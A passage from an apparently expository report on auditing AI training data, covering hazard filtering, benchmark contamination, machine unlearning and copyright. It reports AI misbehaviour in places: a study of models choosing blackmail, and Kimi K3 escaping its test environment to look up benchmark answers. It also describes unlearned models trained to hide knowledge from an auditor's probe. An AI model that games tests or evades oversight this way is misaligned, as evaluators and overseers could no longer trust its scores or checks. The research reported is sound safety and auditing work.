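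These experiments involved retraining, but they added good text rather than removing the suspected stories. They show that the added documents reduce blackmail, but not what caused the blackmail, because text can counteract a behavior without being the opposite of its cause. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues is the closest thing to a removal test, and it makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. But that model was far smaller than Claude and chose between two written options, and its filter removed much more than stories about evil AI.

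## Dangerous capabilities and contaminated tests

A safety auditor often wants to know whether a model can, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer. Searching the corpus for dangerous documents can't settle the question, though it seems like an obvious start. Suppose the auditor finds a laboratory manual on growing a virus. The model may have learned little from it, especially if training made only a single pass over the data. Using the manual also takes skills it doesn't teach, such as working out why an experiment failed. And a model that never trained on the manual may have learned the same procedure from other papers, or may look it up while talking to the user.

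Whether the model can recite the manual usually doesn't matter either. It might recite every page but be unable to answer questions about them, or it might guide somebody through the procedure without repeating a sentence. Recitation matters most when the text itself is dangerous, as with a virus's genome or working attack code.

For most capabilities, the important question is whether a whole class of data influences the model's behavior. The manual probably overlaps with thousands of other texts, so removing it alone would change little. The most direct test is to train a model on the corpus with the whole class filtered out.

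### Training without dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with language models of 6.9 billion weights. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover subjects close to biological weapons but are fairly harmless in themselves, so the score is only a proxy for the real danger. Their filter has two stages:

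1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist. A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents that accompany WMDP-Bio. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look, and they stay in the corpus.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads the others and discards those it judges to contain the unwanted knowledge.

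Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialized material. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged, 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter used the classifier only in the second stage and discarded 4.96% of the documents there.

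The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so the ordinary score is weak evidence of knowledge. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that presents each option separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, although a method that suppresses knowledge after training lowered the score further. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

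This is good evidence that the removed documents, as a group, gave the unfiltered model its knowledge. It doesn't show how much the most dangerous ones contributed, because the researchers deliberately erred toward removing too much. The blocklist also came from documents collected for the same test, so the filter may work better against WMDP-Bio than against the knowledge a weapons maker would need.

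### Fine-tuning and information in the prompt

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to teach it what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP-Bio documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats, but it undid the suppression methods the team tested, so those methods had probably left the capability in the weights.

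Resistance to 10,000 steps still offers little protection against somebody who has the right data. A later study of protein models, described below, estimates that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in chip time. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the larger obstacle, since WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

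The filtered models could also use dangerous information that they had never trained on. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When a prompt included the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models alike did well. The suppression methods prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the abstract. An auditor who tested a filtered model without a search tool could therefore underestimate it. (A person who can find the abstract could also read it without the model, so the model may add little in such cases.)

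Filtering training data seems to work less well against bad behavior than against knowledge. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. Filtering can still reduce bad behavior, though, since Tice and colleagues' filtered model chose misaligned actions less often than their baseline.

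### Filtering viruses out of protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering in models that learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that either included or excluded viral proteins.

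The larger the model, the more filtering reduced its performance on tasks involving viruses. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein, scored by the rank correlation between the predictions and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the increase was almost the same without filtering (0.232) as with it (0.231).

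The average hides large differences between virus families. The table gives the change in correlation for the largest model.

| Virus family | Effect of filtering | Number of laboratory datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviruses, which include HIV | −0.342 | 6 |
| Flaviviruses, which include dengue | −0.294 | 3 |
| Orthomyxoviruses, which include influenza | −0.018 | 9 |
| Siphoviruses, which infect bacteria | −0.010 | 5 |

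Only the retrovirus result is statistically clear. The tiny change for influenza could mean that the filtered model learned what it needed from other proteins, or that the unfiltered model had little ability to begin with. The second explanation has some support, because on the basic task of predicting amino acids, filtering reduced accuracy most where the unfiltered model was best.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker wouldn't have to pay experts to collect them. Fine-tuning on non-viral data, which the filter had allowed, also improved performance on viruses. After fine-tuning only on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model closed 63% of its original shortfall on one set of viral measurements and 33% on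 another. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes are uncertain.

A filter can also remove single tokens and leave the rest of the document, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used language models with up to 1.8 billion weights. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Rathi and Radford also found that filtering does more damage in larger models, and that it takes far more computing to undo than safeguards added later. In the protein models, the share of the training data needed for recovery grew with model size, contrary to Rathi and Radford's result. Token-level filtering also complicates the question of presence, since a filtered manual would be partly in the training data, and a log that lists only document names would not show that parts had been removed.

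### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released results for a model with nearly 3 trillion weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's finding that the model got better at exploiting software flaws with this extra training. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

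Moonshot then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. It has three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
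| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

Removing the data that teaches hacking most openly doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which is evidence that the data contributed to the capability. But the released model is still very good at hacking. It kept 47.7 of the 57.2 percentage points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3, or about 83% of the improvement.

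The rest could plausibly have come from general coding ability, since exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code and testing ideas over many steps. But the filter may also have missed relevant data, and K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Because Moonshot changed both stages at once, outsiders can't tell whether the text or the tasks mattered more.

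The 9.5 points are also the effect of removing security data while keeping general coding data. If either kind could teach most of the skill, removing either alone would have a small effect, as with the ten documents that teach the same fact. To measure what general coding data contributes, Moonshot would have to train a version without it, and that version would be of little use as a product. K3's score can't replace this comparison, because K3 differs from K3.1 Pro in the amount and kind of training as well as in its data.

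Results from another company fit the explanation of general ability. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes a coding model made by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K3. Cognition says that aiming for general intelligence and long tasks also improved the model's cybersecurity skills in particular. On ExploitGym, another test of exploiting flaws, the score rose from 12.1% for the previous version to 27.3%. This is weaker evidence than Moonshot's comparison because it compares two successive products, not two runs that differ only in their data. Cognition lists a score of 20.7% for Kimi K3.1 on the same test. The large gap between that score and the 81% on Moonshot's own test shows that measured "hacking ability" depends heavily on the tasks and the scoring.

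### Checking a developer's filter

Presence still matters when a developer says it has filtered its data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. A capability test can't supply these details, because a low score may only mean that the model is weak, and a high score doesn't prove that the filter failed.

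Records help explain a score like the 81%. In *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning environments. If an auditor with access to both found thousands of tutorials on exploiting the Linux kernel, better filtering might lower the score. If a thorough search found almost none, the developer would need some other safeguard.

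It's much easier to find such a tutorial than to show that none are left. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 random documents from the filtered corpus and experts find nothing dangerous in them. The auditor can then be 95% confident that dangerous documents make up less than about 0.1% of the corpus. A corpus of 400 million documents could still contain almost 400,000 dangerous ones.

The auditor would do better to look where misses are likely, such as among documents that the classifier approved even though they contain blocklisted terms. That search would still miss documents that use other terms or another language. With the developer's cooperation, the auditor could also add known examples to the raw data before filtering and count how many get through. If 6 of 300 did, the filter would miss about 2% of documents like those, though it might miss more of the kinds the auditor hadn't thought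 of.

Membership inference is a poor substitute for these checks, because it rarely detects an individual pretraining document. If the auditor's only concern is whether the model is dangerous, it's better to test the capability directly, both after fine-tuning and with relevant documents in the prompt.

### Test questions in the training data

Direct testing can also be unreliable, because the test questions may be in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. It can make a model look more capable than it is or, on tests of how the model would behave, safer than it is.

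Presence, memorization and influence don't always occur together for a test question, just as they don't for a news report. The question may be in the corpus without having any lasting effect on the model. The model may have memorized the question's wording from a website that didn't give the answer, so its score doesn't rise. Or the score may rise because the model trained on similar questions, even though the exact ones weren't in the corpus.

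An auditor with access to the corpus can search it for the test questions, but finding copies doesn't show that they helped the model. ProgramBench, a test Meta released in 2026, is an example. The model gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The programs include SQLite, a widely used database whose source code is public.

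*ProgramBench Vetted*, Vetto's revised version of the test, warns that some such code may have been in the pretraining data. But Vetto also argues that a model trained on the code can't necessarily retrieve it from the program's behavior alone. An auditor could test this by comparing the model's results on programs with published source code to its results on equally difficult programs with unpublished source code.

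### Detecting contamination from outputs

An auditor without the corpus has to look for traces in the model. With token probabilities, the auditor can use the same scores as in membership inference, but many commercial models don't reveal these. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, describe a method for whole datasets that needs only the model's most likely next token:

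1. The auditor takes a text from the test and asks the model to predict the token at a chosen position, given everything before it.
2. The auditor asks again, this time with excerpts from three similar texts in the same dataset placed in front.
3. The auditor records whether the excerpts turned a wrong prediction into a right one or a right prediction into a wrong one.

The excerpts usually help the model predict unfamiliar text, because they hint at its vocabulary and style. If the model has memorized the text, they help less and can interfere with its recall. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that the excerpts made worse. In one patent from the training data, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent that postdates the training data, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

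Only about one position in ten changes, so an auditor who chose positions at random would waste most queries. Lau and colleagues instead choose 16 positions per text from wording that the text shares with the excerpts. With two queries per position, 100 texts require 3,200 queries.

They tested the method on 11 open models whose training data is public. The table shows how well several methods separated datasets that were in the training data from those that weren't.

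| Method | What the auditor needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' score | Outputs | 0.952 |
| Completing a text from its first 50 tokens | Outputs | 0.732 |
| Loss with the zlib correction | Token probabilities | 0.759 |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | 0.599 |
| Loss | Token probabilities | 0.585 |

The absent datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in period or subject may have helped the test tell them apart. Lau and colleagues doubt that these differences alone explain why excerpts that should have helped made predictions worse. But excerpts can only worsen a prediction that was right to begin with, so predictable text will tend to score higher even if the model never trained on it.

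The method mostly failed on commercial models and larger open ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered as an assistant instead of continuing the text, so their scores were meaningless. Scores for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate older datasets from ones made in 2026. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models. This doesn't show that MMLU was absent from their training data. Lau and colleagues think these models already predict such text so well that the excerpts rarely change their predictions, which leaves few changes to count.

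### Measuring the effect on the score

Even a perfect detector of contamination wouldn't show how many points the contamination added to a model's score. To measure that, researchers have to train with and without the questions. They can add a random half of a test's questions, with their answers, to the training data and compare the model's accuracy on the two halves. Because the split is random, neither half should be systematically easier.

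The comparison needs a fairly long test. Suppose a model answers 65% of the included questions correctly and 60% of the others. With 500 questions in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. Detecting a true gap of that size 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, would take about 1,500 questions in each half.

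Comparing the halves also misses any benefit they share. If the added questions teach the model the test's format, its accuracy rises on both halves. Researchers therefore also need a model trained on none of the questions.

Tice and colleagues' experiment on text about AI shows how much this can matter, although they based the added documents on the test's situations and not on the questions themselves. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on the questions they covered and by 34 points on the others. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore general, and the extra 2 points on the covered questions could be noise. Testing only the finished model would have shown more misaligned choices on the covered questions than on the others, because the baseline model also did worse on them.

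Training data may raise a model's test score without making the model more capable. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on WMDP-Bio documents that a language model had rewritten to contain false information. They expected this to make the models even more ignorant, but the models' test scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess the right options. If so, the data influenced the score without teaching the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

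Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can write new questions of the same kind and compare its scores on the two sets. If the model does much worse on the new questions, contamination is a likely reason, unless those questions are harder. They can check for this by giving both sets to models that finished training before either set existed, since any gap in those models' scores must come from difficulty.

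A model can also get the answers during the test. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping its testing environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Searching the training data would not have revealed this, so an auditor would have needed a record of what the model did during the test.

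## Checking that unlearning has worked

A filter only works on data the developer hasn't used yet. Often the reason to remove something comes later, for example when a patient asks a company to delete their medical record, or when testers find that a finished model can help with cyberattacks. The developer can then try unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it no longer reflects certain data or knowledge. Researchers call the items to be removed the "forget set" and the rest of the training data the "retained data".

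### What "forgotten" can mean

A developer who reports that a model has forgotten a medical record could mean any of these:

| Goal | Claim it denies | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The record is gone from the stored data | Presence, but only for models trained later | Searching the corpus and its copies |
| Nobody can get the text out of the model | Memorization strong enough for recitation | Extraction attempts with many prompts |
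| The model no longer has the knowledge | Influence of everything that taught it | Questions in many forms, repeated after further training |
| The model matches one never trained on the record | Memorization and influence of the record, and also presence if the developer really retrained | Comparison with a retrained model |

A developer can reach one of these goals and miss the others. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a source record doesn't remove its effect on an existing model, and that blocking an answer may leave the knowledge recoverable. A model retrained without the medical record may still have learned the diagnosis from the patient's blog. Removing all of a model's medical knowledge would remove the diagnosis, but the result wouldn't match the retrained model.

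The record may also survive outside the model. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers planted markers in 50 chat histories that a model could use as long-term memory. After they deleted the original entries, the leakage score was still 0.20, because summaries of the chats also contained the markers. Rewriting the summaries lowered the score to 0.11, and deleting both the entries and the summaries lowered it to zero.

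### Retraining and cheaper substitutes

The most direct way to unlearn is to train again without the forget set. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, define exact unlearning by this standard. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and F the forget set, the unlearned model w′ must satisfy

w′ ~ A(D \ F)

The symbol ~ means that w′ has the same probability distribution as the models that retraining could produce. Two retrained models would also differ from each other, so no single set of weights is correct.

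A method called SISA reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' outputs. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. With 20 equal parts, one request takes a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. But 20 requests for random records would on average affect about 13 of the 20 parts, so the method saves much less computation if the developer handles requests in batches. Splitting the data also tends to make the combined model worse.

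Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the forget set. This can damage the model's general language ability, so developers often combine it with normal training on retained data. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, but pushes less as they become improbable. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on retained data and disagree with it on the forget set. RMU, often used to unlearn hazardous knowledge, changes the weights so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random pattern, while activations on retained text stay about the same.

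Unlike these methods, certified unlearning comes with a guarantee, which it borrows from differential privacy. Here the e^ε limit applies in both directions between the unlearned model and a reference model that never used the forget set, with a small extra allowance δ. Most of the proofs require a convex loss, which has a single valley, but a language model's loss isn't convex. Only a few recent methods avoid this requirement.

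*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) introduces a test for such guarantees. The auditor trains a model on the retained data and a random half of some candidate batches, applies the unlearning algorithm to those batches, and then guesses from the resulting model which candidates were in the training data. After perfect unlearning, about half of the guesses would be right. A higher share implies a minimum value for ε. On a set of small images and on text by Shakespeare, two certified methods gave very small minimums, while methods without a guarantee, such as gradient ascent, often gave minimums above 50. At an ε of 50, one probability could be 5 × 10²¹ times the other, so the guarantee would be worthless. The test can refute a claimed ε but can't confirm one, because a better way of guessing might give a higher minimum.

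*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, by Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, shows that even perfect retraining can compromise the privacy of people whose data remain. Suppose a service publishes the exact median salary of its users and recalculates it after every deletion. Someone who had added many fake low salaries could delete them one at a time, and the published median would move up through other users' real salaries.

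### Why the weights can't prove it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an outside auditor can't examine the unlearned weights and confirm that they are what training without the record would have produced, because different data can produce the same weights.

Their argument starts from a single training step, which depends only on the average slope of the loss over a batch. Different batches can have nearly the same average slope. In the earlier example of a model with a single weight that guesses the same number every time, a batch containing 2 and 6 moves the weight toward 4, and so does a batch containing 3 and 5, so nobody could tell from the new weight which batch the developer had used.

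Suppose the person who contributed the 6 wants it removed. The developer could replace every batch in the training log that contains the 6 with one that has the same effect, and leave all the checkpoints as they were. The edited log describes a run that never used the 6 and ends in the same model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. If unlearning only means having weights that training without the item could have produced, the developer has met the definition without changing the model.

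They compare the model to a Lego castle built from bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and another has an identical one, the builder can claim that the brick in the castle was the other friend's all along.

A training log is better evidence that somebody trained a model than that they unlearned a record. A thief who has stolen only the finished model would have to invent the entire log, but a developer who wants to avoid unlearning already has the true log and has to alter only the steps that used the record.

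Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular algorithm, so the auditor has to examine the process. This also applies to certified methods, because the certificate covers the algorithm and the auditor must still check that the developer used it.

Researchers disagree about how easy forging is in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that a verifier who repeats the recorded steps can detect existing forgeries, because their errors are larger than ordinary rounding differences. This check requires the log and the ability to recompute it, so an auditor who has only the weights cannot use it.

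The process can also be made harder to forge. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), the developer proves cryptographically that it carried out the unlearning, and uses verifiable random numbers to choose the batches, so it can't pick convenient ones. The random seed that Choi and colleagues compute from the dataset serves a similar purpose. But a near-copy, such as the second website's copy of the Vatican report, could still replace the deleted item in any batch, because it would move the weights almost exactly as the deleted item did. The developer therefore also has to prove how similar each batch item's effect is to the deleted item's, so that the verifier can flag suspicious items.

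An auditor can still find evidence that unlearning failed. If the model still reproduces long passages of the patient's record, the developer's account of the unlearning process hardly matters.

### An audit that checks its own yardstick

Many researchers test unlearning with membership inference. They compare the model's scores on the records it was meant to forget with its scores on records it never trained on, and take an AUC near 0.5 to mean that the model has forgotten. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested whether the AUC is near 0.5 for a model that has certainly forgotten the records.

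The experiment used two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights. Each was fine-tuned on 1,000 records, and then a fresh copy of the original model was fine-tuned on only 800 of them. The other 200 were the forget set. The second version is the retrained reference, since its fine-tuning never included those 200 records. The membership score was a record's loss in the model being tested divided by its loss in the original model. The whole experiment was repeated three times with different random choices.

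The audit first checks the membership score on the retrained reference. If the reference's AUC is outside the range 0.45 to 0.55, the auditor is not allowed to use that comparison to judge any unlearning method. The table gives the reference's average AUC for records from two public benchmarks.

| Records | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, scientific abstracts | 0.474 | 0.473 |
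| BookMIA, passages from books | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, with new comparison records | Not tested | 0.523 |

An AUC of 0.122 indicates as sharp a separation between two groups as an AUC of 0.878. By the usual reading, exact retraining had therefore failed badly on BookMIA, even though the retrained model had never been fine-tuned on the records in question.

The comparison records caused the problem, at least for Qwen. BookMIA divides its passages into those that were probably in the pretraining data of older models and those that probably weren't. Gulati and Wunder had taken the forget set and the retained data from the first group and the comparison records from the second, so the score could reflect differences between two sets of books. When they drew the comparison records from unused passages in the first group instead, the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after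 seeing the problem and tried it on only one model.

This would have been easy to miss, because the AUC on BookMIA before any fine-tuning was about 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Fine-tuning on 800 passages probably also improved the model on other passages from the same group, much as Banaei and colleagues' model improved on scientific papers that they hadn't inserted.

The audit next measures how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. For a set of records P, the shift is

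shift(P) = [L(unlearned, P) − L(fine-tuned, P)] / [L(retrained, F) − L(fine-tuned, F)]

where L is the average loss. A shift of 0 on the forget set means that the loss there hasn't changed, and a shift of 1 means that it has changed as much as retraining would change it. Suppose the loss on the forget set is 2.0 in the fine-tuned model and 2.5 in the retrained one. If an unlearning method raises it to 2.3, the shift is 0.6.

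Repeating the fine-tuning on all 1,000 records with new random choices gave a shift very close to 0. A routine update on 200 new records, with no deletion, gave shifts of 0.132 on the scientific abstracts and 0.063 on the books. An auditor who saw a shift of 0.1 could therefore be seeing the effect of a routine update.

Only then does the audit judge an unlearning method. A model passes if it meets all of these conditions at once:

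- The AUC for membership is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The shift is at least 0.5 on the forget set and no more than 0.2 in either direction on the retained data.
- Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, rises by at most 10% on the retained data and on other text.
- The run finished without numerical errors.

In the example above, a rise of 0.05 in the loss on retained data would be a shift of 0.1 and would raise perplexity by about 5%. The model would therefore pass if its AUC was also in range.

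Exact retraining passed in all three runs with Llama on the scientific abstracts. No tested version of gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB did, though each included further training on retained data. Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent at seven strengths, and at four of them the average AUC was within the range for forgetting. But at those strengths, perplexity on the retained data rose by a factor of between about 13 and 49 million. The forgotten records were no longer detectable because the models had mostly stopped working. On the books with the new comparison records, a strong version of gradient ascent had an AUC of 0.501, closer to 0.5 than the AUC for retraining, but failed the other conditions.

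Averages over runs can also hide failures in individual models. At one setting, the average shift and the average perplexity were both acceptable, but only one of the three models met both conditions, and none met the condition for membership.

The thresholds are judgments, and the lower limit of 0.5 for the shift is lenient, since a model could pass with only half of the change that retraining makes. The AUC is calculated over 200 records together, so it might not change much if the model remembers a few of them well. The results cover what small models learned in LoRA fine-tuning, not what they learned in pretraining. The audit also requires retraining the model. A developer who can do that for a given request might as well release the retrained model, so the audit is mainly useful for testing a method that takes less compute on a few requests before relying on it for many.

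### Knowledge that comes back

A method could pass such an audit and fail later, because developers keep training their models and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight one. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distance Is Not Enough* with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the share of an answer that the model must be given before it can complete the rest. After making each model unlearn some of the authors, they trained it for one more pass, either on the retained authors only or on the forgotten ones as well. The table shows the average results for a model with 1 billion weights.

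| Method | After unlearning | After training on retained data | After training on retained and forgotten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Chen and colleagues' pruning | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 |

RMU's extraction strength roughly quadrupled after training on data that didn't include the forgotten authors. This must be recovery of old knowledge, because the retrained reference reached only 0.071 even after Chen and colleagues trained it on the forgotten answers. A model that had lost the answers couldn't have relearned them to 0.742 in a single pass.

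Their own method sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retained data. Little of the removed knowledge returned after further training, but the model's general score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. A milder version lowered the score less, but more of the knowledge returned.

Further training can also restore hazardous knowledge after unlearning. RMU lowered the accuracy of a model with 14 billion weights from 58.3% to 47.9% on the cybersecurity questions of WMDP, the benchmark that also supplied O'Brien and colleagues' biology test. One pass of training on retained data raised it to 55.2%, undoing about 70% of the reduction. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of further training raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights that had undergone RMU by 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

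A model that doesn't recover knowledge after further training hasn't necessarily unlearned it. Some models in the TRIAGE study recovered little because their general behavior had already collapsed. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the 14-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions barely changed, and further training didn't raise it. The noisy model looked very resistant to relearning only because it had never lost the knowledge.

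*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation for why erased knowledge can return after training on unrelated data. Further training moved the weights back almost exactly along the direction in which erasure had pushed them. If that also happens in large models, erasure mostly displaces knowledge, and ordinary training can restore it.

### Traces inside the model

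An auditor with access to the weights may find remaining knowledge before anyone restores it. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 publicly released models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors by eight methods. They asked each model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name. When the model didn't output the name, they translated the activations in its middle layers into the words they would favor, and checked whether part of the name was among the top ten.

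Their score puts the result on a scale between two known models:

score = (rate in unlearned model − rate in reference) / (rate in original model − rate in reference)

If the name turned up in 60% of cases in the original model, 10% in the retrained reference and 45% in the unlearned model, the score would be 0.7. The median score across all 398 models was 0.69. The name turned up more often than in the reference in 85% of them, and for 73% the difference was too large to be chance. The median differed a lot between methods. It was 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO.

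Models with higher scores recovered more of the forgotten knowledge when Song and colleagues trained them further, which supports the idea that the score measures something real. But the score couldn't predict which facts would return, so a patient can't use it to find out whether their own record is safe. It also stops working if developers train against it. When the researchers trained models to lower the score, it fell, but the models recovered more of the forgotten knowledge than before. The training had made the knowledge harder to detect with this score. An auditor should probably keep at least one such test that the developer can't train on.

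*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods suppress a model's outputs but leave the knowledge inside it. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed that an image classifier can pass output tests about 97% of the time while its internal representations of the supposedly forgotten data remain unchanged. They propose comparing those representations before and after unlearning instead of relying on output tests.

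### Similar items left in the data

Sometimes the knowledge survives because other items in the training data contain the same information. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and other small pictures, some of which had several altered versions in the data. They then retrained from scratch without the original picture and tried to reconstruct it from the model. The reconstruction still closely resembled the original when the data contained altered versions of it, but hardly resembled it when there were none.

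They found something similar in language models with 1 to 3 billion weights, using eight approximate unlearning methods and questions that each had many paraphrases. After they removed one question and its answer, the model could usually still answer the paraphrases. When the paraphrases had been in the training data, it could often still answer the original question.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure of unlearning, even for exact retraining, because they think unlearning should remove all of an item's influence, including what similar items share with it. Under Xue and colleagues' definition, retraining can't fail because it is the standard. For example, if the first website asks a developer to remove its copy of the Vatican report, a model retrained on the second website's copy meets the request as worded, but it will still have learned nearly every sentence.

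Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that, for images, developers also remove the items most similar to the target. That would suit a developer who wants to get rid of the content, but it would also delete data that nobody asked to remove and that may belong to someone else.

### One person's record and a hazardous skill

A patient's record is a specific item, so the developer can specify exactly what to leave out when retraining. Unlearning succeeds if the unlearned model matches the retrained one, and a difference in either direction counts against the method. If the unlearned model assigns the record a much lower probability than the retrained one does, an attacker may be able to tell that the record was once in the training data and that someone wanted it removed. Xu, Du and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU in which a form of gradient ascent strongly suppressed the forgotten answers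 but produced a model that differed from the retrained one. This lowered the method's privacy score, and it ranked higher when that score was left out.

With a hazardous skill, nobody can list all the items to leave out, because the skill may come from thousands of documents and from general ability. The closest thing to a retrained reference is a model trained on filtered data, like those of O'Brien and colleagues. The unlearned model can know less about viruses than that reference, as long as it stays useful for other things. The important measure is the most that a determined user could get out of it. As with the laboratory manual, membership scores and recitation tests are almost no help in measuring this.

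The threat also differs between a patient's record and a skill. Somebody who already has the record gains little by fine-tuning a model on it. The more relevant danger is that ordinary further training restores the record for people who don't have it, so an auditor should repeat the extraction tests after training the model on retained data. But somebody with a few virology papers might gain a great deal by fine-tuning on them if that also restored the rest of what the model had unlearned. For a skill, the auditor should therefore fine-tune on hazardous material too, and compare the result with the effect of the same training on a model that never had the skill.

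Tests for personal data need to examine records one by one, because an average can hide a record that the model still reproduces. The average score on a set of questions is more informative when testing whether a skill has been removed, but a model that does badly on WMDP might still help an attacker with the one step they couldn't manage alone.

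## Copyright, data protection and responsibility for harm

The law determines whether a patient can make a company remove their record from a finished model, whether a newspaper can demand payment, and whether somebody harmed by a chatbot can sue. These questions depend on different claims about the training data, so a newspaper that proves its articles were in the corpus may win one kind of case, but the same proof may be nearly useless in another.

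### Copying to build a corpus

A developer has to copy a book before training on it, and most American copyright suits against AI companies are about that copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending suits over generative AI. Developers often admit that the work was in their training data and argue that copying it was fair use. Fair use is an exception in American copyright law that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

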